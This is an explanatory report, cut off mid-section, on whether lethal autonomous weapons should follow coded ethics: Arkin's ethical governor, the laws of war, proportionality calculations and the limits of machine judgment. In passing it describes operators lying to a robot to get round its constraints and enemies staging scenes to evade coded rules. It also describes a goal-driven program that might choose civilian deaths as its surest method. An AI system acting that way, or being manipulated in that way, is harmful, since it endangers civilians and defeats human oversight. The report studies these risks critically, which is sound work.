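# Should Autonomous Weapons Be Governed by a Machine Ethics Grounded in Human Emotion?

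## The question and the background it needs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some engineers, among them the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin, have proposed building ethics into the software of such weapons, including something like guilt. In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, Kevin LaGrandeur (2015) asked what a robot ethics that contains emotions should be based on. Arkin's answer was the laws of war together with the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force. LaGrandeur thought those codes too narrow for battlefields that keep getting broader. He also doubted the value of guilt, which in software could begin only after an atrocity, and he worried that a machine able to really feel it would be able to suffer. He did not dismiss the project, and he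 called its motive noble. His chapter *Emotion, Artificial Intelligence, and Ethics* (2015) describes the hope behind it, which is that emotions will eventually lead to robots with moral codes. His question reverses that order, because people have to decide what the code is for before they can say which emotions would serve it.

People who argue about killer robots tend to mix up three questions. The first is what conditions an attack must meet to be morally acceptable, whoever or whatever carries it out. The second is whether emotion belongs in that standard, in the machine, or in the people who build and command it. The third is who is entitled to choose.

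Emotion could have a role in the weapon, in the rules it follows, or in the person who approves its attacks, and any one of these is possible without the others. Arkin's design puts emotion in the weapon but not in the rules. The weapon keeps a running number, which he calls guilt, to help it follow ordinary legal rules. An engineer could instead derive a rule from human compassion, such as never firing on anyone who is rescuing the wounded, and give it to software with no emotional states. Or a military could leave the rules and the software alone and require an officer capable of pity to approve every attack. So even if soldiers need compassion to judge well, it does not follow that a missile does.

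Who should choose the standard is a separate question, because being competent to make a decision does not confer the authority to make it. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor gives the example of a robot that is competent to decide what a woman should eat next, though she could still justifiably prefer to decide for herself. Those who might choose a standard for weapons include engineers, militaries and states, and states have not agreed. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), governments opened a path towards an international agreement on these weapons on 21 November 2026. Most of them wanted it to be legally binding. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant.

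### Weapons that pick their own targets

This report follows the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on who picks the target. If an operator picks particular targets, or a specific group of them, and the weapon engages only those, the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous. Weapons that arguably meet the definition of fully autonomous have existed since the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could already detect and destroy enemy radar emitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area for a target and destroys itself when it hits one). It can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

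Other cases are less clear. Forces in Libya used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves, but an operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each target. So autonomy depends partly on engineering and partly on what a weapon's owners permit, as Just Security observes.

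How much ethics a weapon needs depends on what it is likely to encounter. A Harpy targets one kind of signal, so its commander can do most of the moral thinking before launch. A drone that targets men with rifles in a town will encounter policemen, farmers guarding livestock, and soldiers trying to surrender.

### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own decisions conform to moral standards. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2022) says that the field, narrowly understood, covers which standards to implement, such as utilitarian principles or duties. Widely understood, it also covers whether people should build such machines at all and whether there are moral decisions they should never delegate. Critics of autonomous weapons often raise these wider questions, but a proposal for better software can answer only the narrow one.

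Moor sorts machines into four levels by the role ethics plays in them. The lowest level includes any machine whose actions have ethical effects, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Next are *implicit* ethical agents, which behave well because their designers built ethical considerations into them. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that sounds when an aircraft nears the ground and the cash machine that checks a balance before paying out. A munition that disarms itself outside a fixed boundary is also implicit in this sense. An *explicit* ethical agent identifies and processes ethically relevant information and works out what to do, even where principles conflict. Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed attack against coded rules and blocks those that fail, is meant to be an explicit agent. At the highest level are full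 ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor held that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it, and that they can do so without consciousness. A chess program, for comparison, plays good chess without being aware of anything. Misselhorn is more careful about the phrase because it recalls Immanuel Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely conforming to it. A machine cannot act from duty in Kant's sense, because it has no will and no inclinations that could pull against the moral law. The chess comparison also has a weakness when applied to weapons. Nothing defines a justified killing as definitely as the rules of chess define a win, which is why the choice of moral basis matters.

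### The few laws of war that matter here

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit conduct in armed conflict. The principle of *distinction* is the first customary rule in Henckaerts' *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (2005). The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and may direct attacks only against combatants. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

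Combatants are legitimate targets at all times unless some protective rule covers them. *When you have to shoot, shoot!* notes that this includes while they sleep, eat or take a bath. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) reproduces an Army example in which the prescribed response is to shoot an unarmed soldier from a force declared hostile who sees you and does nothing but stare.

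*Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that state practice has also made it customary law. Nobody has fixed what "excessive" means. At a course for US Army lawyers in April 2007, Wright asked a legal planner from the Israeli military, a Red Cross legal adviser and a prominent American commentator whether there was any consensus on it. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was just "unreasonable". An engineer who wants to code the rule has to choose a threshold within that range.

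The law also protects people who are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines a combatant as hors de combat if he is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Nobody may target him as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Medics are protected as a separate group. They wear an emblem and, according to the ICRC, never take part in the fighting.

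### One case and three theories

Suppose an enemy soldier with a rifle on his shoulder is crossing open ground towards his own lines. On his back he is carrying a wounded comrade who can no longer stand or fight. An autonomous weapon overhead has both men in view, and its munition would hit both.

The carrier is a combatant who is neither a medic nor surrendering, so he remains a lawful target even while he helps a wounded man. The man on his back is hors de combat, and nobody may aim at him. Lawyers disagree about whether someone attacking the carrier must take the harm to the wounded man into account. *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*, by Sari and Tinkler, discusses a similar case in which an air strike leaves all but one of a group of fighters dead or disabled, and the remaining fighter mounts a machine gun among the wounded. The treaty rule on proportionality mentions only civilians.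 The Pentagon's manual concludes that attackers generally need not count harm to wounded enemies on the battlefield, on the ground that those men accepted the risk. Sari and Tinkler find this puzzling and argue that attackers must limit such harm to what is unavoidable and justify it by the military benefit.

American practice has at times been stricter than the manual. Adams, an Army major, describes a policy of counting wounded fighters as noncombatants, which he thinks went beyond what the law requires. In his hypothetical, a bomber crew spots one wounded Islamic State fighter at the target, cannot get quick approval from the Secretary of Defense to strike again, and flies home. The man dies hours later anyway, and his comrades retrieve the weapons.

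The law therefore leaves the weapon's designers with a decision to make, and moral theories differ on how to make it.

**Rule-based ethics**, which philosophers call deontological, holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. People have duties and rights, and a good outcome alone does not justify violating them. A weapon built on this basis would check the attack against a list of prohibitions, so its decision would depend on which rules someone had chosen. It would be permitted to fire under the Pentagon's reading of the law of war, but it would have to hold fire if the list included a duty never to kill someone who poses no present threat. Much of the debate about coded ethics overlooks this choice of rules.

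**Consequentialism** holds that the right act is the one with the best expected results. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures results in well-being and gives everyone's equal weight. Suppose, crudely, that only deaths count, that firing kills both men, and that both would survive if the weapon held fire. Let *p* be the probability that the carrier returns to the fight and kills, and *n* the number of people he would then kill. Holding fire leads to *p* × *n* expected deaths and firing leads to two, so a utilitarian fires only if *p* × *n* is greater than two. The weapon should let them go if there is a one-in-ten chance of one further death, but fire if the carrier is likely to kill five. The verdict depends on estimates that nobody on a battlefield can make well, and on counting enemy lives equally, which few armies accept.

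The main moral argument for autonomous weapons is that precise and reliable machines might respect the law better and so do less harm. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes this argument as results-oriented. The ICRC considers the enduring arguments against these weapons to be those that hold in any context, in peace as well as in war. Such objections would still apply if the weapons improved.

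**Virtue ethics** holds that the right act is what a person of good character would do. Such a person is courageous, just and humane, and has practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. A soldier like this might notice the rescue before the rifle and let the pair go, although the law allowed him to shoot. If the carrier were heading for a machine-gun post that had a platoon pinned down, the same soldier might fire. He could explain either choice afterwards, but he could not have written out in advance the conditions that separate them, which a programmer would want from him.

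### Reason and feeling

The choice between these theories reflects an older dispute about where moral standards come from. Rationalists hold that reason can establish what is right without feeling, while sentimentalists hold that moral judgments, or moral facts themselves, ultimately depend on emotional responses. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt notes in *The Moral Emotions* (2003) that philosophers have mostly sided with reason since Plato, and that research from the 1980s onwards shifted attention towards emotion.

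In the case of the two soldiers, a rationalist would say that someone who felt nothing could still work out that shooting a rescuer is wrong, perhaps because no one could consistently want every army to do it. A sentimentalist would say that this reasoning has to start from something people care about, and that it could not begin without compassion for the two men. Sentimentalism is compatible with the three theories. David Hume, its most famous defender, wrote largely about virtues, but a sentimentalist can just as well endorse strict rules and trace their authority to human feeling.

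Even if sentimentalism is right that moral judgment requires emotion, a weapon that feels nothing could still conform to the moral judgments of people who do feel, though it would make none itself. Moor similarly suggested that designers could give robots that lack empathy a database of human needs and of the behaviour that signals them, so that the robots would have information about emotions without feeling any.

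### Moral emotions, functional and felt

Haidt defines the moral emotions as those linked to the interests or welfare of society as a whole, or at least of people other than oneself. He looks for two marks. A moral emotion is easily triggered by events in which one has no stake, as when a photograph of a suffering child arouses pity in a stranger. And it inclines people to act in ways that help others or uphold the social order. Both are matters of degree, so there is no sharp boundary around the class. Haidt sorts the main ones into four families:

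- *other-condemning*: contempt, anger and disgust
- *self-conscious*: shame, embarrassment and guilt
- *other-suffering*: compassion
- *other-praising*: gratitude and elevation (the response to seeing great goodness in others)

Haidt uses "moral" descriptively, so he counts emotions that lead to vengeance as part of human moral nature. Anger, one of his clearest examples of a moral emotion, typically brings a wish to get back at whoever acted unfairly. He and John Sabini showed people film clips of injustice and asked them to rate different endings. Viewers disliked endings in which the victim forgave and grew, and preferred the wrongdoer to suffer, to know why, and if possible to suffer in public. Anyone who proposes giving a weapon moral emotions has to specify which ones, because vengeful emotions would make it more dangerous.

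Psychologists often break an emotion into components: a triggering event, a facial expression, a change in the body, a conscious experience and a tendency to act. A *functional* emotion is an internal state that guides behaviour as an emotion does, whether or not anything is felt. A *felt* emotion is consciously experienced. Haidt's two marks concern the trigger and the tendency to act, and an engineer can build both. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin adopts Haidt's four families and treats guilt as a functional emotion, a mechanism that changes a robot's behaviour so that the event that triggered the guilt happens less often.

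Haidt, however, was classifying states that people already feel. His criteria distinguish guilt from fear, but he did not design them to test whether a machine has guilt. Functional guilt could make a weapon more cautious, which engineers can test, without giving it any understanding of what it had done. Felt guilt would raise LaGrandeur's worry about suffering, because the weapon's makers would then have duties to it as well as to the people it might kill.

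## Rules: the laws of war written as program constraints

A weapon can follow rules without having emotions, but it needs a list of acts that its makers forbid or require and a way to tell whether the attack it is about to make is on the list. Arkin's ethical governor was an attempt to build such a system. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

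### Why Arkin started from existing law

Arkin's case begins with how badly people follow existing rules. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and even fewer of the marines (38%) thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect, and just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Arkin concluded that normal people can't realistically be expected to follow the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield. His goal was a machine that follows them better than people do, even if it still makes mistakes. A robot has one clear advantage because it need not protect itself and so can hold fire when it is unsure.

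If the problem is that soldiers break the laws of war, the natural response is to program those laws into the machine. States have already agreed to them, so engineers do not have to invent and defend a morality of their own. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, adds that people can write the code without time pressure and have colleagues, critics and interest groups check it, whereas a soldier has to decide under fire.

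In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argue that the laws of war and the rules of engagement state what they require and forbid clearly enough to be programmed in first-order predicate logic, the ordinary logic of objects and their properties. They thought a care robot, by contrast, might need deontic logic, which has special operators for obligation and permission. They even argued that a robot that strictly follows the law shows compassion towards civilians and the wounded, because lawmakers have already written much of that compassion into the law. On this view, the weapon itself does not need emotion.

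The argument from agreement applies to only part of the code, though. States negotiate the laws of war, but each military writes its own rules of engagement, and in Arkin's design every instruction to fire comes from those rules.

### From sensor to trigger

The governor sits between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Its name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. Let ρ stand for a response by the robot and *P*<sub>l-unethical</sub> for the set of all unethical lethal responses. The governor has to guarantee that, for every response the robot actually makes,

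ρ ∉ *P*<sub>l-unethical</sub>

If a proposed lethal response belongs to the forbidden set, the governor must replace it with an acceptable one or with the null response, ø, which means doing nothing. By itself this condition tells the robot very little. Everything depends on what belongs to the set, and the programmers settle that by writing constraints. Each constraint is a record with a fixed format, like this one from the prototype:

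| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

When the robot proposes to fire, the software works through the following steps.

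1. It turns data from the sensors, the mission orders and outside intelligence into logical assertions, for example that the target is inside a designated kill zone or close to a medical facility. It recomputes these assertions every time the robot proposes an action.
2. It checks the preconditions. Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, there must be a military need, and the robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If the certainty is too low, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
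3. It tests the prohibitions. Every one of them must come out false, and a single true one blocks the attack. If an identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies him as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take him prisoner.
4. It tests the obligations. At least one must be true, meaning that the rules of engagement positively require force here. If none is, the robot carries on with its mission without firing.
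5. It looks for the combination of weapon, aim and release point that is likely to stop the target with the least collateral damage, and it holds fire if no combination is proportionate.

When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the planning software, so that it can look for another course of action, and shows the human operator which constraint led to the block. Briggs notes in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that Arkin also proposed a component that would let the operator override the governor by entering credentials, which the system would keep for later review.

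The fourth step is stricter than the law because it lets the robot shoot only when its orders require it, while a soldier may shoot any lawful target. But the design also builds in answers to questions that lawyers have not settled, such as whether an attacker must count harm to the wounded man on his comrade's back as collateral damage. Arkin's algorithm presumably would count it, because it treats wounded men as noncombatants. Nobody negotiated that answer, which follows from how a few lines of the program classify people.

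### The funeral

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot mission simulator. In the scenario they describe most fully, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft flies a hunter-killer mission along a set route. It is authorized to engage groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside the kill zones. No high-priority targets are known to be in the area, so military necessity is low. The software underneath the governor is deliberately crude and by default attacks any enemy it has identified.

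The aircraft finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral inside a kill zone, and the underlying software orders an attack. The governor collects evidence and retrieves the active constraints. Both conditions of the cultural proximity rule are met, because the aircraft has identified the target and the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The governor suppresses the attack and makes the reason available to the commander.

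Most people would want this answer, but the simulation supplied the facts that there was a cemetery and that the men near it were fighters. Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's case studies assumed accurate recognition and gave the system suitable information at the start. The test therefore showed that the logic works on true statements, but not that an aircraft could arrive at those statements from its sensor data.

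The coded rule is also broader than the legal rule it came from. The full description bars attacks on cultural property, while the logical form bars attacks on anything *near* it. Someone had to choose the broader version, and someone would have to decide what distance counts as near.

Under this rule, the governor protects the mourners because they are in a cemetery, whereas people are troubled by the burial, the grief and the relatives who may be standing among the fighters. If the same men buried the same comrade in a field behind a farmhouse, the cultural rule would not apply. The attack would then depend on whether the orders required it and how many bystanders the software counted. A programmer could add a rule about funerals, but would have to anticipate the case first.

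### Seeing what the rules mention

Arkin's team assumed accurate target discrimination in the fog of war, but admitted that it was then beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to become better at it than people eventually, because of faster processing, more kinds of sensor and data from many vantage points. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher still described the step from sensing to logical evidence as a particularly under-explored part of the field.

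Image recognition has improved enormously since Arkin's prototype, and weapons such as Russia's V2U reportedly rely on AI to find their targets. But deployment does not establish how accurate these weapons are, and some of the distinctions the law draws are harder to see than others. A tank is recognizable by its appearance, but a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities may look exactly like one who is not, since the difference lies in what he is doing and why. Surrender is also partly a matter of intention, so better cameras help only up to a point in identifying either.

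The governor's logic makes some of these errors more dangerous than others. The robot holds fire if its sensors fail to identify a target, because a precondition is missing. But if they miss a cemetery or a clinic, the program has no evidence of the site, so it evaluates the prohibition as false and nothing blocks the attack. Engineers could instead require positive evidence that no protected site is nearby. That would make the weapon safer, but it would fire much less often in any town, which its buyers might not accept.

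### How much a rule leaves unsaid

A machine with perfect perception would still have to work out what the law requires. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), written from the US Military Academy at West Point, disputes that this is the easy part, because much of the law rests on vague words. For example, one article of Additional Protocol I requires forces operating at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. That rule could be very restrictive or require almost nothing, depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read, and people learn the current reading from a community's practice.

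Legal rules also depend on one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, which no one could deduce from the sentence alone. Arkin draws on both the laws of war and rules of engagement, and the rules of engagement can permit attacks that defeat the purpose of the laws. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, Schieman writes, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that appear to be giving life-saving care. The attack is lawful because the vehicle has no emblem, but it defeats the purpose for which the convention protects ambulances. The soldiers also have a reason to attack, since fighters have often used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.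 A governor with both texts in memory would find no prohibition and would choose a weapon if its orders called for force.

LaGrandeur's complaint that military codes are too narrow for broadening battlefields therefore applies much more to the governor's prohibitions than to its obligations. Narrow obligations are safe because the governor holds fire when none covers a situation, but it won't block an ordered attack that no prohibition covers. For example, an order to engage enemy vehicles anywhere in a district takes one line, while whoever writes the accompanying prohibitions has to anticipate everything that might be parked there.

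Briggs shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable, using a rule much simpler than any law of war. A robot in a room with towers of coloured soda cans must not knock down any tower that its operator does not own. The red tower belongs to someone else, so the robot refuses an order to knock it down. The operator then turns the robot to face the red tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans because nobody programmed it to infer that this would topple them. The programmer can add that inference, but then has to account for a red tower hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower that could fall onto it. If he adds every inference that might matter, the robot may have too many to work through in time to act. This is a version of what philosophers of AI call the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without considering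 all of them.

Arkin's governor has the same kind of gap. It checks lethal responses, and the standard example is firing a weapon. A drone that sends a target's coordinates to an artillery battery doesn't fire a weapon itself, so the governor would presumably allow the message unless someone had classified it as lethal.

People can also lie to the machine. Briggs's operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. When the designers make the robot rely on its own sensors, the operator says that the owner has just given him the tower. So they build a robot that stops accepting claims from anyone who has given it an improper order. This makes it useless to honest users, because someone who forgot which tower was whose can no longer explain the mistake. To do better, the robot would have to infer what the operator knows and wants. In war, an enemy also has strong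 reason to learn the rules and stage scenes that trigger or evade them.

Briggs thought nothing in principle prevented a solution, and large language models, developed after he wrote, make many such everyday inferences easily. But using a learned model to fill the gaps would undermine the governor's attraction, which was that anyone could read its rules. Schieman observes that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only a close approximation of the rule that targeting civilians is always illegal, and nobody could be sure how close. He also called such systems brittle outside their training data. He wrote when ChatGPT was new, and models have since become far more capable, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than his objection about opacity. An obvious compromise is to have a learned system describe the scene and explicit rules decide what the weapon may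 do. People could then inspect how the rules led to a decision, but they still couldn't inspect how the learned system produced its description.

### Whether morality can be written down at all

Some philosophers think the trouble goes deeper than missing rules. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that no list of rules could ever be complete, however long the programmers worked at it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) sets out their argument like this:

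1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

The objection to the weapons also depends on the premise that those who act in war must be capable of moral judgment. The three take this premise from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight.

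For the second premise they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that however subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike people as wrong. The funeral in the field behind the farmhouse is a small example. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles play any part in moral judgment, which he thought always responds to the particular case. Others say that applying a principle already requires judgment, so judgment cannot consist of principles.

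The first premise, which assumes that a computer can do only what somebody has spelled out for it, looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that a machine could infer its own standards from many sample cases without anyone stating the principles, and machine learning has since become the normal way to build capable AI. Purves and his colleagues could answer that imitating people's verdicts is not the same as judging. The dispute would then be less about codes than about what judgment consists of. They leave that question open, but mention consciousness and practical wisdom among the candidates.

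MacIntosh offers a way to reject the additional premise, arguing that moral labour is divided. Legislators make laws, police officers arrest people and judges sentence them, and an officer who is good at gathering evidence need not know how to select a jury. No one in the system has to be wise about everything, as long as the system as a whole behaves as a wise agent would, and even then people tolerate some error. A machine that takes over one job therefore needs only the part of morality that belongs to that job, and must do the job at least as well as the fallible people it replaces. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) likewise stresses that these weapons are highly specialised, and gives Harpy as an example.

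Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the same idea with invented numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgment selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a weapon with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Given those error rates, it is hard to insist on using the soldier. Purves and his colleagues concede some of this and rely on a separate argument that the weapon would still not be acting for the right reasons.

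MacIntosh's reply works better the narrower the weapon's job is. It works well for Harpy but less well for an infantryman's job in a town, because much of the moral discretion in war lies with the person who sees the target, at the bottom of the hierarchy. MacIntosh says that people at lower levels test the decisions of those above them, much as data test a theory, for instance when the police report that a law is not working. A soldier who declines a shot that his orders allow, and explains why, does this for his commanders. A weapon that reports only breaches of its existing rules won't show them that a rule is missing. MacIntosh also concedes that morality may require someone to violate any given code. So his reply justifies giving a weapon a simple code where commanders can keep it out of situations in which the code should be broken, for example by sending it only against radars or ships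 far from civilians.

### A case that no program can decide

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) tried to prove a limit that no improvement in software could remove. In their story, a villainous engineer who claims to have reformed delivers new control software for a railway switch, along with its full code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software would ever, on any input, send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. There is exactly one right answer and the robot has all the relevant information, yet no algorithm can decide every case of this kind correctly.

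The proof uses Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could examine any program with any input and always report correctly whether it would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. D runs for ever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops if H reports that it would run for ever. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H reports about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

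This applies to the railway because, for any program B, one can write switch software that reads an input of length *n*, runs the first *n* steps of B, and misdirects the train only if B stops within those steps. Every run is short, but a fatal input exists if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether switch software could misdirect the train could therefore also solve the halting problem. In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving convoys, and drones land on suspicious vehicles to inspect their programs. The drones must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious.

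The paper describes its scenario as artificial, and it is. The theorem concerns a judge who must be correct about every possible program, and the paper leaves open how often real software would cause trouble. It also doesn't claim that a human inspector would do better. The result also doesn't rule out a cautious machine. The drone could try the inputs one by one, and it would eventually find a malicious one if any existed. If it attacked only then, it would never hit an innocent convoy, though it might let a guilty one go while it was still searching.

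Engineers can also avoid the problem by writing programs that are easy to check. Englert and colleagues oppose developing these weapons at all, but recommend that makers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Dennis and Fisher describe such a check on Ethan, a system for unmanned aircraft. The check verified that Ethan would choose a plan that broke an ethical principle only if every other available plan was worse. A similar proof for the governor could show that it never fires while a prohibition is true, but not that the cemetery was on the map. Englert and colleagues also foresaw that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a massacre by its weapons as a provably unavoidable exception.

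### Lawful and right

Even a weapon that obeyed every applicable rule could still act wrongly, since, as Schieman says, one can follow the law and act immorally. Where the law is too permissive, a commander can add a prohibition to the governor, such as one on shooting men who are carrying the wounded, or simply not order the weapon to fire on them. A rule that is too strict is harder to correct. If fighters set up a mortar in a churchyard and were about to shell a refugee camp, the weapon would hold fire while the refugees died, because the prototype's cultural proximity rule has no exception. An operator could override it if one were in contact and had time.

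Rules about conduct also don't address whether the war is justified. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish *jus in bello*, the rules for fighting, from *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may go to war. Arkin says he is mostly concerned with the first. Suppose a state invades a peaceful neighbour with weapons whose governors never fail. The weapons spare civilians and churches and accept surrenders, but they kill the neighbour's soldiers, who are lawful targets because they are combatants, even though they are only defending their homes. Such machines "inherit their goals from us", according to the Blog of the APA. Here the invader supplies the authorisation and the orders that oblige the weapons to fire. It also determines military necessity, because that depends on how much a target matters to the mission, whatever the mission is.

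Most human soldiers will also fight in an unjust war, and the law does not blame a private for his government's aggression. MacIntosh assigns the decision to go to war to a commander-in-chief. But soldiers can desert, refuse or mutiny, and a government planning an invasion must take that into account. It would have less to fear from an army of obedient machines. A weapon might also start the fighting. Phillips (2021) notes in *The Automation of Authority* that less attention has gone to whether weapons could begin hostilities without human oversight and still meet the legal conditions for going to war than to whether they can follow the rules once fighting has begun.

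Adding a rule against taking part in an unjust war would not stop a government from using the weapon in one. To apply the rule, the weapon would need evidence about who attacked whom and whether the stated reasons for the war were true, and most of that evidence would come from the government that deployed it. Governments nearly always maintain that their own wars are just, so an invading government would program the weapon to treat its war as just, or delete the rule.

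## Consequences: weighing expected harm against military advantage

Arkin's governor first checks a proposed attack against prohibitions and orders. If the attack passes, the software compares different ways of carrying it out and estimates the damage each would do, which is a consequentialist calculation. The main argument for building autonomous weapons at all is also consequentialist, but it does not depend on whether the weapons make this calculation. A weapon that did not estimate damage could still save lives if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Even if a weapon took correct account of every death, owning it could increase deaths by leading a government to start more wars.

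### How the governor chooses an attack

Arkin's team armed their simulated drone with a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. They made up figures for each weapon's chance of destroying a given target and the distance within which it would kill bystanders or damage buildings. Against a small convoy, the gun had a 2% chance of success, the missile 20% and the bomb 90%. But the bomb could kill noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away, compared with 20 feet for the missile.

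The software begins with the most effective weapon. It goes through the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate that combines casualties and damage to buildings. It then compares that estimate with the limit set by the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no expected collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. If the estimate is too high, the software tries a less effective weapon, and it holds fire if no weapon passes.

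In one simulation, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. A legal prohibition rules out any release point that would damage the hospital, and hitting the apartment building would do more damage than the necessity of the mission allows. The software finds a release point that spares both buildings. The drone may drop a bomb there even though it could kill the people in the taxi, because the calculation counts their lives but does not weigh them heavily enough to stop the attack.

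Arkin and colleagues see this as combining two moral theories, in which prohibitions protect the rights of civilians and a utilitarian calculation reduces harm within those limits. But the calculation favors military success. Because the search starts with effectiveness, the software never considers the missile if the bomb's damage is within the permitted level, even if the missile would kill far fewer people. When the permitted level is 5, no category of damage is forbidden. Arkin's team called the values in their table hypothetical, but a real weapon would need some values in their place.

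### Double effect and double intention

The governor's last step draws on the *doctrine of double effect*, which dates from the Middle Ages. Under this doctrine, an attacker is excused for killing innocent people in war, even if he foresaw their deaths, as long as he did not intend them and the harm is proportionate. For example, a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory may be excused even if he knows the blast will kill a family next door. A pilot who bombs the family to frighten the factory's workers into staying at home acts wrongly under the doctrine, even if the same number of people die and the same production stops. A strict consequentialist would judge the two raids alike because their outcomes are the same.

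The political theorist Michael Walzer demanded more in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Under his principle of *double intention*, the attacker must intend both to hit the target and to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible, even if this makes the attack harder or more dangerous for him. The first pilot might have to fly lower, where he can aim better but the enemy can more easily shoot him down.

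In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues list double intention among the moral requirements that go beyond the law. Part of it is already law, because attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Walzer mostly adds a willingness to accept losses in order to protect them further. A soldier may lose his life this way, while the loss of a robot is mainly financial. The philosopher Erich Riesen argues on the Blog of the APA that losing the hardware is not directly a moral loss, so people might reasonably hold robots to stricter limits on collateral damage than soldiers and require them to be surer of their targets. Double intention is therefore easier to demand of a machine, provided that its owner is willing to lose it.

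Both principles are about intentions, which makes them harder to define in software. An engineer can only approximate an intention by the quantity that the program is built to increase. The governor's search rewards destroying the target and penalizes civilian deaths, so nothing in it favors aiming at civilians. But a program able to generate a wider range of plans, and rewarded only for stopping a convoy, might select hitting a civilian lorry to block the road as the surest method. Double effect forbids that, because the attacker would be using the deaths as a means. A penalty for civilian deaths would make the program less likely to choose the plan, but only a separate prohibition would rule it out.

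### What a civilian death counts for

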